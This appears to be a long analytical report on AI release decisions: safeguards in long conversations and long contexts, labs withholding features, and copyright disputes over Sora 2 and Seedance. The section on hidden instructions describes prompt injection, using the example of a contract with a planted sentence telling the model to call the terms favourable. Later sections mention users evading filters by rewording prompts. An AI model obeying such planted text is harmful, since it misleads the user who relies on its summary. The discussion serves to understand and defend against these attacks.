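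OpenAI was already reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. A week after the admission, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

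According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations. The company chose both the tests and the standards behind these results.

In 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, short notes that carry earlier warning signs forward so the model no longer has to pick out one worrying message from hundreds. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error in a summary could affect every later reply. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about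 mental health.

### Abilities that appear only with more material

Tests that use only short prompts can miss a model's abilities as well as its weaknesses. When Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, it gave the example of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and a single grammar manual. The model could not translate into Kalamang without reference material. With the manual and some example sentences in its context window, it translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

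The same could happen with a dangerous ability. A model might find a flaw only after reading the whole program, or be able to follow a specialist method only after reading the manuals. Labs that test for weapons or cyber risks therefore need to give the model the documents that a well-prepared attacker would have.

A model can work through more material than its context window holds. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused over millions of tokens on long tasks and using its own notes to improve its work. A model that takes notes can continue after its window is full, so a shorter window slows long tasks but may not prevent them.

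### Hidden instructions and private letters

When a model reads a document, it may follow instructions that someone has planted there, an attack known as prompt injection. A supplier could, for example, hide a sentence in a contract telling the model to describe the terms as favourable. A user can check a two-page letter for such a sentence but is unlikely to read 2,500 pages before asking for a summary. The risk is greater if the model can also send email or change files.

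Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, and Yang reports that Google improved Gemini 4 Argon's protection against such attacks. An average score on such a benchmark does not show how well a model resists a single sentence planted in a very long file. The *LongGuard* results are a reason to test that separately, although they concern filters for unsafe content rather than injected commands.

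Long inputs also raise a privacy problem that the user's consent cannot solve. Someone who uploads years of correspondence also uploads letters from friends, patients or employees who never agreed to it. Their exposure depends on how long the developer keeps the material, because a thief who obtained one stored prompt could read several years of someone's private life. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable had to accept 30 days of data retention, whereas OpenAI offers approved API customers Zero Data Retention.

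### Why few tests use the full window

Full-length tests are expensive because testers have to repeat them under many conditions. The benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues adapted has 176 harmful prompts in its public test set. Testing each prompt with four kinds of padding in two positions takes 1,408 runs at each length. Sending these to GPT-6 Astra once would cost about $14 at 1,000 tokens each and about $25,000 at 900,000 tokens each. Testing an agent that calls the model repeatedly during a task would cost more. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens of padding, partly because of the expense.

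A small research group may find $25,000 prohibitive, but a lab that spends billions on computing can afford it, so cost is a weak reason for such a lab to leave the test out. The difficulty of judging the results is a better one. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 47 hours to read a single million-token input. Labs therefore use other models as graders, and a grader may overlook a harmful passage in a long transcript for the same reasons a filter may.

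Anthropic's system card lists its test of the full context window under capabilities. Its safety chapters cover single prompts, conversations, computer use and prompt injection, but its table of contents lists no separate test of refusals at a million tokens. The card would be more useful if it gave the refusal rate for the same requests at several context lengths, so that customers could see where the rate starts to change.

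### No known delay over context length

Gemini 1.5 Pro is still the closest example of a delay, and Google's stated reasons were practical. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, first to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), then to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The choice of partners suggests that Google was concerned about cyberattacks rather than long documents. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its persistence on long tasks, a behaviour separate from how much it could read.

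Evidence of weaker safeguards did not lead to a withdrawal either. OpenAI kept ChatGPT available while it worked on the problem it had admitted, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 knowing its conversation scores.

Context length alone would be a poor reason to delay a model. Safeguards can weaken within a dozen turns, so cutting the window from a million tokens to 128,000 would not fix that problem. A lab would do better to launch a hosted model with the longest window it has tested for safety, then extend the window as testing continues. A developer that publishes the weights has to finish that testing before release.

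## When do labs hold a capability back, and does it help?

Labs hold back whole models, single features and longer outputs, sometimes because they fear misuse and sometimes to save computing power. Waiting has helped most when the developer or its partners used the time to fix problems before the public release. It has helped less with voices and video, because competitors usually offered a similar ability within months or already sold one.

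### What a lab can limit

| What the lab limits | Example | Who can still use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 | At most, its own staff |
| The choice of users | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 | Those organisations |
| One feature | Google launched Gemini Omni Flash without speech editing | Nobody outside Google |
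| Length | Google capped Omni's clips at 10 seconds | Everyone, in shorter pieces |
| Age | OpenAI opened the first Sora only to adults | Users aged 18 or over |
| Region | Google's API does not let users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK edit uploaded video | Users elsewhere |
| Subscription | In the Gemini app, Google offers 15-second clips only on its top plan | Anyone who pays |

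Labs often combine these limits. In October 2026, a developer in Paris could use Omni to edit a clip the model had generated, but not one filmed on a phone. Google lists that regional limit without explaining it. A legal dispute can also delay a launch, as it did for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

### GPT-2, Voice Engine and the first Sora

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but did not publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

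Outside researchers used those months to study how believable the text was and whether software could detect it. OpenAI released the full model with a detector that recognised the model's text about 95% of the time, and reported no strong evidence of misuse by then. This may be because the delay prevented misuse or because there was little to prevent.

OpenAI held back its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, for more than two years. It first developed the model in late 2022 and described it publicly in March 2024. Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A year after the announcement, OpenAI still had not opened the model to the public.

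The first Sora, a video generator, had the best-documented delay. OpenAI showed it on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, 298 days later. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes how the company used the time. Early in the year, testers tried a version without the safeguards planned for the product. More than 300 artists and other early users made over 500,000 requests in nine months. From September, testers in nine countries attacked the product itself and produced more than 15,000 clips and images.

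Testers found faults that OpenAI could fix before launch. Prompts set in a medical situation or a fantasy world weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. Testers also used their most worrying clip to make a worse one, which they could not have made with a single prompt. They found other gaps in how the system handled uploads, because a user could upload a harmless picture and edit it into something forbidden.

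By launch, OpenAI could measure how well some of its filters worked. The filter for detecting children caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic images of adults. Another filter caught 98% of test cases of deceptive election content, though about one in nine of the cases it flagged was a mistake. For nudity, checking the prompt stopped 97.25% of the test cases, and also checking the finished video raised that only to 97.59%.

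OpenAI also used the time to improve the product. Artists said that a visible watermark interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download clips without one. Those clips still carried C2PA data, but that data is easily lost. Early access therefore led OpenAI to weaken one safeguard while strengthening others. The version of Sora that OpenAI launched was also faster than the one it had shown in February, so speed and cost probably contributed to the delay. The last round of outside testing took up at most 99 days of the 298-day wait.

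OpenAI kept several limits after the launch. It let only some users upload images or video of real people, monitored their use of the feature closely, and banned uploads showing minors. It capped clips at 20 seconds and rewrote prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. Users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area did not get access until February 2025.

OpenAI announced and launched Sora 2 on the same day in September 2025, first for invited users in the United States and Canada. It relied on filters and consent features instead of a long delay like the one before the first Sora's release. NewsGuard tested Sora 2 two weeks later and found gaps in the filters.

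### Gemini Omni's missing speech editor

Google took a similar approach with Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026, releasing the model widely without its most obviously dangerous feature, the ability to change audio and speech. Google offered the model to subscribers and promised it free that week to users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google said it was still testing the audio and speech feature and wanted to understand how to offer it responsibly. It did not describe a test that the feature would have to pass.

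Google made an exception for avatars, which 9to5Google compared to a similar feature in OpenAI's Sora app. The Next Web reported in its headline that Google had held avatars back, but described them in the article as part of the launch. In July Google brought avatars to Google Vids, its video tool for work. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*, reported that users could create an avatar from a selfie and a short voice recording, and that Google allowed only the account holder's own likeness.

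The exception shows that Google was worried about consent. Omni already generates speech for avatars and invented characters, and changing a filmed person's words presumably takes a similar amount of computing, so cost is a poor explanation for the restriction. The difference is that the filmed person may not know about the edit.

Google restricts voices more tightly than faces in its API. Developers can supply up to three video clips, each up to three seconds long, to show Omni what someone looks like. The model ignores the sound in those clips, and developers cannot upload separate voice recordings. Google also blocks images of "certain recognizable people", which presumably protects celebrities more than neighbours or colleagues.

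Users can also partly get round the restriction. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* product page, they can combine a video with an image of a character, who will then match their "motion and dialogue". A user could film themselves giving a speech and put someone else's face on it. The result would probably keep the user's own voice, making it less convincing to anyone who knew the victim, but it would still appear to show the victim saying words they never said.

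### Is speech editing still off?

Developers still could not edit speech in late October 2026, according to Google's instructions for Omni 1.1. They also could not extend an uploaded video of someone talking by adding more dialogue. They could do this with a video that Omni had generated, so the restriction again applied to real people but not to invented ones.

Google's restriction on changing recorded speech probably remains in place more than six months after launch, though nothing the company published with Omni 1.2, released on 5 November, confirms it. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) described more natural dialogue and better lip-syncing, but both concern speech that the model generates. In late November, Google DeepMind still listed no tool for changing recorded speech on its product page. Google had withheld the feature so publicly that it would probably have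 announced its return.

### From 10 seconds to 15

Google's Nicole Brichtova gave two reasons for capping clip length, according to TechCrunch's *Google’s Gemini Omni turns images, audio, and text into video* (2026). The company wanted to get the model to more people, and it expected that most of them would not yet want much longer videos. eWeek likewise reported that a shorter limit made the model easier to offer to a broad consumer audience.

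The cap lasted 170 days, but Google loosened it before it ended. In *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, Nangia and Fortin (2026) announced version 1.1 on 27 August. That version let users extend a clip by 10 seconds at a time, up to 40 seconds in total. Version 1.2 then raised the limit for a single pass to 15 seconds.

If Google charges by the second, the 30% price cut that Nangia announced with the new limit makes a 15-second clip cost 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much as a 10-second clip did before. Google could therefore offer clips 50% longer for about the same price. These figures don't show Google's actual costs, but they are consistent with Google rationing computing power.

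Google's choice of which customers got longer clips supports the same explanation. Oberoi reported that 15-second clips in the Gemini app were only for subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the top plan, while Google Vids offered them at no additional cost. If Google had thought the extra five seconds dangerous, it probably would not have included them free in another product. The old 10-second cap offered little protection anyway, since a fake confession can fit in 10 seconds and anyone can join two clips together.

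### Telling a safety hold from a cost-saving one

A lab may give a safety reason for a limit that also saves it money. If the lab lifts the limit for everyone on its top plan, it is probably managing demand, since a fraudster can buy a subscription too. A lab worried about misuse would ask who the customer is and what they intend to do.

Requiring payment can still make a product somewhat safer, because a card makes a user easier to trace. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, opened a test version of its product in January 2023, and within days people were using it to make celebrities appear to say abusive things. In response, the company limited cloning to paying customers, which would deter a prankster more than a criminal with a stolen card.

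Another sign that a lab restricted a capability for safety is that the restriction targets the harmful use. OpenAI's limit on uploading pictures of real people to Sora did this, because such pictures are used to make intimate deepfakes. A cap on the length of every video, by contrast, affects cartoons as much as deepfakes. Safety was also probably the reason if the lab lifts the restriction after improving a filter or a consent check, while cost is more likely if the limit rises when the price falls.

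GPT-2 is an unusually clear case of a lab withholding a model for safety reasons. People who downloaded the model would have run it on their own computers, so OpenAI would have saved almost nothing by withholding it. The ten-month wait for Sora is harder to classify because OpenAI was making the model both safer and faster.

### Genie 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Google's Genie models generate a virtual world that a user can move around in. Google showed Genie 3 in August 2025 and gave a small group of academics and creators access to it, partly to learn about its risks. In January 2026, almost six months after first showing the model, Google opened it to Ultra subscribers in the United States. It showed Genie 4 in October 2026 and opened it to top-tier subscribers in November.

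The shorter wait may mean that Google had learned enough from Genie 3, or that it was ready to launch sooner. Limiting access to subscribers does little to screen out misuse, but it makes commercial sense. Genie has to keep generating new images for as long as someone explores, so each user takes up expensive computing power throughout a session.

Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview mainly by the work they did. In April 2026, the company said the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Ordinary customers could not get access by buying a more expensive plan.

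Anthropic has since kept the same division between its public Fable models and its restricted Mythos models. Ordinary customers get most of the benefit, but the arrangement depends on Anthropic's ability to choose trustworthy users for the Mythos models and keep everyone else from using them.

### How soon others caught up

A delay protects the public only while people cannot easily get the same ability elsewhere. The table compares the date a lab first showed or withheld an ability with the date others offered something similar. It includes Veo 3's sound, which Google did not withhold, to show how long a new video ability remained exclusive.

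| Ability | First shown or withheld | Offered by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation at GPT-2's full size | OpenAI, 14 February 2019 | Open copy by two recent graduates, 22 August 2019 | 189 days |
| Realistic video from text | OpenAI's Sora, 15 February 2024 | Luma's Dream Machine, 12 June 2024 | 118 days |
| The same, with open weights | OpenAI's Sora, 15 February 2024 | Tencent's HunyuanVideo, 3 December 2024 | 292 days |
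| Voice cloning from a short recording | OpenAI's Voice Engine, 29 March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 14 months earlier |
| The same, with open weights | OpenAI's Voice Engine, 29 March 2024 | Coqui's XTTS, September 2023 | 6 months earlier |
| Video with sound | Google's Veo 3, 20 May 2025 | xAI's Grok Imagine, August 2025 | Under 3 months |
| The same, with open weights | Google's Veo 3, 20 May 2025 | Character.AI's Ovi, October 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
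| Attacks on software flaws | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM 5.3 (open weights), by November 2026 | About 7 months, in part |

Apart from voice cloning, open-weight versions arrived roughly four to ten months after the original, though these are only a few well-known cases. The later models were often worse. Dream Machine made clips of about five seconds at launch, whereas OpenAI had shown Sora videos lasting up to a minute. GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox but not Chrome, so it matched only part of what made Mythos Preview dangerous. The original developers' lead in quality therefore lasted longer than some of these gaps.

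Secrecy can achieve little once others know that a method works, as the copying of GPT-2 shows. Two graduates used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing to build their own version from OpenAI's published description. Modern frontier models cost far more to train, which better protects their developers against small teams like this one but not against a large competitor.

The case for delaying Voice Engine was weak from the start, because criminals could already buy voice cloning from one company or download it from another by the time OpenAI described it. Omni's speech editing, which Google withheld, was also a more convenient version of something that already existed. In 2020, researchers in India published Wav2Lip, software that matches a filmed person's lips to any recording, and a user could combine it with a cloned voice.

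Withholding an ability that is already available elsewhere should still prevent some abuse, but more by casual users than by organised criminals. Combining two pieces of software to make a fake takes time and some skill, while a feature in the Gemini app takes a one-sentence prompt. A bored teenager may use the app but give up on combining the software. A fraud gang that expects to steal $100,000 will do the extra work.

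### What the extra time can buy

The best argument for waiting is that some protections work better before release. OpenAI's testers found ways around Sora's filters while the company still controlled who could use the model. If OpenAI had launched Sora in February, users would have found some of the same faults, and a few would have used them to hurt someone.

Holding back a model helps more when the risk is that it will find software flaws than when the risk is that it will copy faces or voices. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker with a better model cannot use that flaw against them, so a few months' lead could give Anthropic's partners lasting protection. No similar fix makes a face or a voice impossible to copy, but a delay still allows time to develop consent checks and detectors, or to persuade banks to change how they identify customers.

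A fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as it did when GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox. Partners in a programme such as Glasswing therefore need enough time to distribute their fixes as well as write them. The number of computers that have installed the fixes before attackers get a comparable model is a better measure of success than the number of flaws found.

A delay can also keep a capability from the public until a particular date has passed. OpenAI opened Sora to the public 34 days after the American presidential election of November 2024, so nobody could use the public product to make fakes for that campaign. But holding Sora back was less useful because other video generators had been available since the summer.

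Holding a capability back does not guarantee that anyone will use the time well. A lab could wait six months and do little beyond making the model cheaper. Outsiders can judge a delay more easily if the lab publishes what testers tried, what they found and what changed. OpenAI published much of this for Sora, but only on launch day. Google has said less about Omni's speech editor, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is close to release or whether anyone is still working on it.

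### Power, publicity and less careful suppliers

A restricted release gives an advantage to the users the lab chooses. A large company with Mythos Preview could search its software for flaws while a small hospital supplier without access waited. The lab also decides who counts as trustworthy, and its partners may include its own customers and investors. Solaiman raised this concern about concentrated power for closed systems in general.

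Anthropic would reply that everyone benefits when the makers of common software repair it. A hospital, for example, can install a safer browser without having access to Mythos Preview. This argument is persuasive for widely used products but weaker for specialist software that no partner examines. A lab can reduce the unfairness of restricted access by publishing its selection criteria, letting smaller organisations apply and setting a date to review the restriction, which becomes harder to justify as an emergency measure the longer it lasts.

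Critics also suspect that labs like to call a model too dangerous to release. The claim makes the model sound powerful, and the lab loses nothing by holding back a product that isn't ready. Critics accused OpenAI of this over GPT-2. In November 2024, some of Sora's early testers briefly gave the public access to it to protest what they said was OpenAI's use of artists for unpaid testing and good publicity.

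OpenAI said it had shown Sora early to get outside advice and to let the public know what was coming. Both are useful. A bank, for example, cannot prepare for an ability it has never heard of. But competitors also learn from a demonstration what is possible and what customers want. Luma's product appeared less than four months after Sora's first clips. A lab that wants to allow as much time as possible for preparation could brief banks, election officials or software companies privately before showing the ability to everyone.

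Anthropic may have gained attention from Mythos Preview and still been right to restrict it, since a model can be dangerous even if the lab also wants publicity. Evidence about what the model can do is a better way to judge a restriction than speculation about motives, which is one reason to give outside testers access during a delay.

The hardest objection to holding a capability back is that users may go to a less careful supplier. Someone who switches from Omni to an open-weight model avoids Google's filters and watermark. When xAI matched Veo 3's sound in August 2025, the public could turn to a supplier with looser rules. That looseness became clear later, when Grok produced nudified photographs.

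How much this matters depends on how many people switch to another tool. Suppose 1,000 people a month would each use Omni's speech editor to make one deceptive fake. If Google withholds the editor and 300 of them find another tool, the restriction prevents 700 fakes, but the other 300 may carry no watermark. The restriction still reduces total harm unless an unmarked fake does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a marked one. If 900 people switched, the restriction would prevent only 100 fakes and make the other 900 harder to trace.

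Legitimate users also switch to other products, and those who stay can't make useful edits. A teacher cannot correct one wrong word in a recorded lesson, and a film-maker has to call an actor back to repeat a line. Google could help many of them by allowing speech editing only in footage of the account holder, whose face and voice it already checks before creating an avatar.

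## How did rights holders change Sora 2 and Seedance?

Rights holders, the people and companies that own copyright or control the use of a likeness, won changes to both products within days of launch. OpenAI dropped its opt-out rule for copyrighted characters about a week after launching Sora 2. Three days after launching Seedance 2.0, ByteDance promised to restrict faces and characters. Studios' threats also delayed Seedance's release outside China, but they probably had little to do with the end of Sora, which cost OpenAI far more than it earned. People without the backing of a studio, union or estate won much less.

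### Characters, living people and the dead

OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025 with separate rules for copyrighted characters, living people and dead people. Only the rule for characters was opt-out.

| Who or what appears | Rule at launch | Rule after the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A copyrighted character | Users could generate it unless the owner opted out | Users needed the owner's permission |
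| A living person | The person had to opt in by recording a cameo | The same, with stronger filters and finer control over cameos |
| A dead public figure | Users could generate the person freely | Users could do so unless the estate objected |

Someone who wants to use a copyrighted character usually has to ask the owner first. OpenAI reversed this order, so owners had to find out about the app and tell the company what to exclude. OpenAI required consent from living people from the start but did not protect the dead in the same way. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI still allowed the likenesses of dead celebrities after the early complaints.

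A single clip can need permission from both a studio and an actor. In a video of Bryan Cranston as Walter White, his character in *Breaking Bad*, a studio owns the character and Cranston has a say over his own face and voice.

### What each complaint changed at OpenAI

In Sora 2's first week, users made videos of a Nazi SpongeBob and advertisements for "Epstein Island" toys, according to Creative Bloq. Media companies complained of infringement, as did the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would move towards an opt-in system and give rights holders more control over the use of their characters.

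Some users were furious, complaining that so many of their requests now triggered warnings that the app was practically useless. Others got round the new filters by changing a character's name or uploading unofficial pictures of the character.

OpenAI changed cameos on 5 October. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said that people could now attach written instructions to their own likeness, for example to keep it out of political videos or stop it from saying a certain word. Altman had expected people either to share their likeness with everyone or to keep it private, but many wanted to share it without having it say offensive things. OpenAI could probably have learned this from a small trial before launch.

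The next dispute was about depictions of dead people. Users had posted many videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on the app, many of them insulting, and on 16 October OpenAI and King's family announced an agreement. OpenAI stopped disrespectful depictions of King while it worked on better safeguards, and it let the representatives of other dead people ask it to exclude them. Rosenberg objects that this leaves estates to search the internet for misuse and then request its removal. Two weeks earlier, the studios had refused roughly the same arrangement for their characters. Estates with lawyers can manage these requests, but nobody will make one for a dead person whose heirs have never heard of Sora.

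Cranston's complaint was different, because OpenAI's rule for living people should already have protected him. Sora 2 had produced his likeness without his consent, so the filters had failed. On 20 October, OpenAI announced an agreement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and it strengthened its safeguards to better enforce the existing rule.

In early November OpenAI responded to a Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli, Bandai Namco and Square Enix. *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI said many anime fans want to interact with their favourite characters, but that it had added safeguards against generating well-known characters without their owners' consent. The association had also asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without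 permission, which OpenAI's reported response did not address.

The advocacy group Public Citizen made the most far-reaching demand, writing to Altman and the US Congress on 11 November to call for OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. It argued that the company had rushed the app out to beat competitors. OpenAI kept the app running. It had extended Sora to Android phones in the United States, Canada and several Asian countries a week before the letter.

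### Disney's $1 billion agreement

Once OpenAI needed permission to use characters, it had a reason to license them. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to buy a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The licence did not include actors' faces or voices.

Disney planned to show Sora videos on its streaming service and to use the model for early visualisations, marketing and special effects, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Disney had objected to unlicensed copies, but it was willing to let fans generate its characters on terms it had negotiated. Few other rights holders own anything that an AI company would want as much.

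### Hollywood's letters to ByteDance

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop soon went viral. Other users rewrote the ending of *Stranger Things* or had Superman fight the Marvel villain Thanos on Mars.

Most of the dates below come from a timeline that accompanies Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) and is labelled as AI-generated.

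| Date in 2026 | Days after launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 0 | The MPA accused ByteDance of using copyrighted work on a large scale |
| 13 February | 1 | SAG-AFTRA condemned the model; the Japanese minister Kimi Onoda announced plans to investigate |
| 15 February | 3 | A ByteDance executive announced temporary limits on realistic faces and protected characters |
| 20 February | 8 | The MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter |
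| 26 February | 14 | Onoda confirmed that Japanese authorities had asked ByteDance for adjustments |
| 16 March | 32 | Two US senators demanded a shutdown; Caixin confirmed that ByteDance had paused the global launch |

Disney took the first formal step with a letter from its lawyer, who wrote that ByteDance had carried out a "virtual smash-and-grab" of characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Baby Yoda, according to The Decoder. Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. had also sent letters by 19 February, when Axios published *Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom* (2026). Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) notes that this was the association's first such letter to a major AI firm. It had responded to Sora 2 only with public criticism.

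The MPA wrote five days after ByteDance announced its limits, so the studios evidently did not think the announcement was enough. ByteDance had said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but had not explained how. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), the MPA wanted measures it could verify because users were still producing recognisable characters and scenes.

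According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the studios wanted ByteDance to stop users from generating the studios' characters and to stop training its models on their films. A developer can meet the first demand with filters in a few weeks. The second could mean retraining the model without the disputed material, at great expense, and an outsider would have trouble checking that the company had done it.

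### When Seedance 2.0 opened abroad

ByteDance paused the global launch of Seedance that it had planned for mid-March, and did not publicly explain why. Caixin and TechNode both cited people familiar with the matter who linked the pause to the copyright disputes. The timing makes that explanation credible.

The model opened outside China on 26 March, 42 days after its Chinese launch. That day CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, announced access for some of its paying users, according to The Standard's *ByteDance quietly rolls out SeeDance 20 globally*. Access began in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. ByteDance's cloud division also offered the model to businesses in more than 100 countries, but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

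No Film School, a website for film-makers, reported that CapCut was bringing Seedance 2.0 to the United States, and the AI vendor Atlas Cloud dates this to 7 April in *Is Hollywood Trying to Shut Down Seedance 2.0* (2026). If that date is right, American users got the model only 12 days after the first foreign users, even though American studios had complained most loudly about it.

The studios had gained more from ByteDance's new safeguards than from the delay to its launch. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that before the foreign launch, ByteDance blocked CapCut from making videos from pictures or footage of real faces and from generating copyrighted characters. Every clip carried a visible watermark, an invisible one and C2PA data. ByteDance also hired an outside company to attack the model and promised to look for infringing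 videos itself.

These protections had gaps. With inventive prompts, testers could still get characters that strongly suggested a real person or a famous role without quite copying either. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says no one outside the company knew whether CapCut's safeguards also covered videos made through other companies' software. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* described the ban on real faces as part of "this initial rollout", which left ByteDance free to lift it later.

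### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March, two days before Seedance opened abroad, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API.

Cost is the best-supported explanation. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Its daily users peaked at around a million soon after the app's launch, then fell to less than half that. At 500,000 users, the loss comes to $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the $20 subscription that included Sora. With fewer users, the loss per user would have been higher.

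OpenAI also wanted Sora's computing power for other products. Before announcing the closure, it reportedly moved the processors to a new model for programming and business, code-named Spud. The Sora team proposed a new video model that would work inside ChatGPT, but the company decided it would cost too much to train. By then, Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th among video generators on Artificial Analysis.

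Falling use made the cost harder to justify. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Stricter filters may have contributed, since users complained in October that they could no longer make the videos they wanted. Fading novelty may also have contributed, and no published figures separate the two effects.

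Little evidence suggests that controversy directly drove the decision. On 23 March OpenAI described how users could upload photographs of family and friends, and a company retreating from disputes over likeness would be unlikely to relax its rules at the same time. The loudest complaints were also months old by then.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora probably came before the collapse of the Disney agreement, although The Next Web lists that collapse among the events leading up to the closure. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) quotes Disney as respecting OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business", which reads like a reaction to the news. According to Axios, OpenAI was winding down its work with Disney, and no money had changed hands. Disney's planned $1 billion investment would have covered about 1,000 days of Sora's losses, although OpenAI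 would have given up shares for it. OpenAI's willingness to lose that investment suggests that it valued the processors highly.

### Seedance 2.5 and the August agreement

ByteDance had good reason to settle with the studios before releasing its next model widely. On 31 July it launched Seedance 2.5 on its Chinese services, and CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) announced that subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America would get it within a week. The announcement did not include the United States, although it did offer American subscribers the company's new image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro. A general problem with the American market would have kept both models out, so ByteDance was apparently more cautious about video.

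On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that usually sets out intentions and creates few enforceable duties. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes a shared framework for the video and image models in TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, and ByteDance's creative apps CapCut and Dreamina. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, described several months of "constructive engagement" since the February letter. According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA says ByteDance took its feedback and added new safeguards.

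The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that neither side has explained what those safeguards are, and TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* also found few details. Both parties' statements are about protecting characters and films in the models' output. They did not announce any payment for past training or promise to stop training on the studios' work, so ByteDance appears to have settled only the demand about output, which was the cheaper one to meet. The studios may have accepted this because clips of their characters did more immediate damage than training, which nobody could see.

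Some evidence suggests that the new filters work. In August the trade publication Deadline reported that researchers had found Seedance 2.5 to be blocking attempts to copy Hollywood characters. The summary of that report in WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* doesn't identify the researchers or give the number of prompts or the success rate. The finding is plausible, given how much ByteDance wanted the agreement. But without those details, it can't show how Seedance would handle someone who rewords a request several times, which is how NewsGuard got past many of Sora 2's refusals.

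ByteDance released its 4K version more gradually, letting 20 studios and directors try it before general access on 16 November. Professionals can judge whether such a model is good enough for cinema, but they are less useful for testing copyright filters, because a studio has little reason to use its trial to copy another studio's characters.

### Why letters worked faster than regulators

A studio can write to the developer on the day it sees an infringing clip, because its lawyers know which characters it owns and don't need a vote, consultation or new law. A regulator usually has to establish that it has authority, collect evidence and hear the company's side before acting.

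The threat was also financial, because American law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. A claim over 1,000 films and episodes could therefore reach $150 million. A cease-and-desist letter increases the risk, because a company that ignores one will struggle to argue later that it did not know it was infringing.

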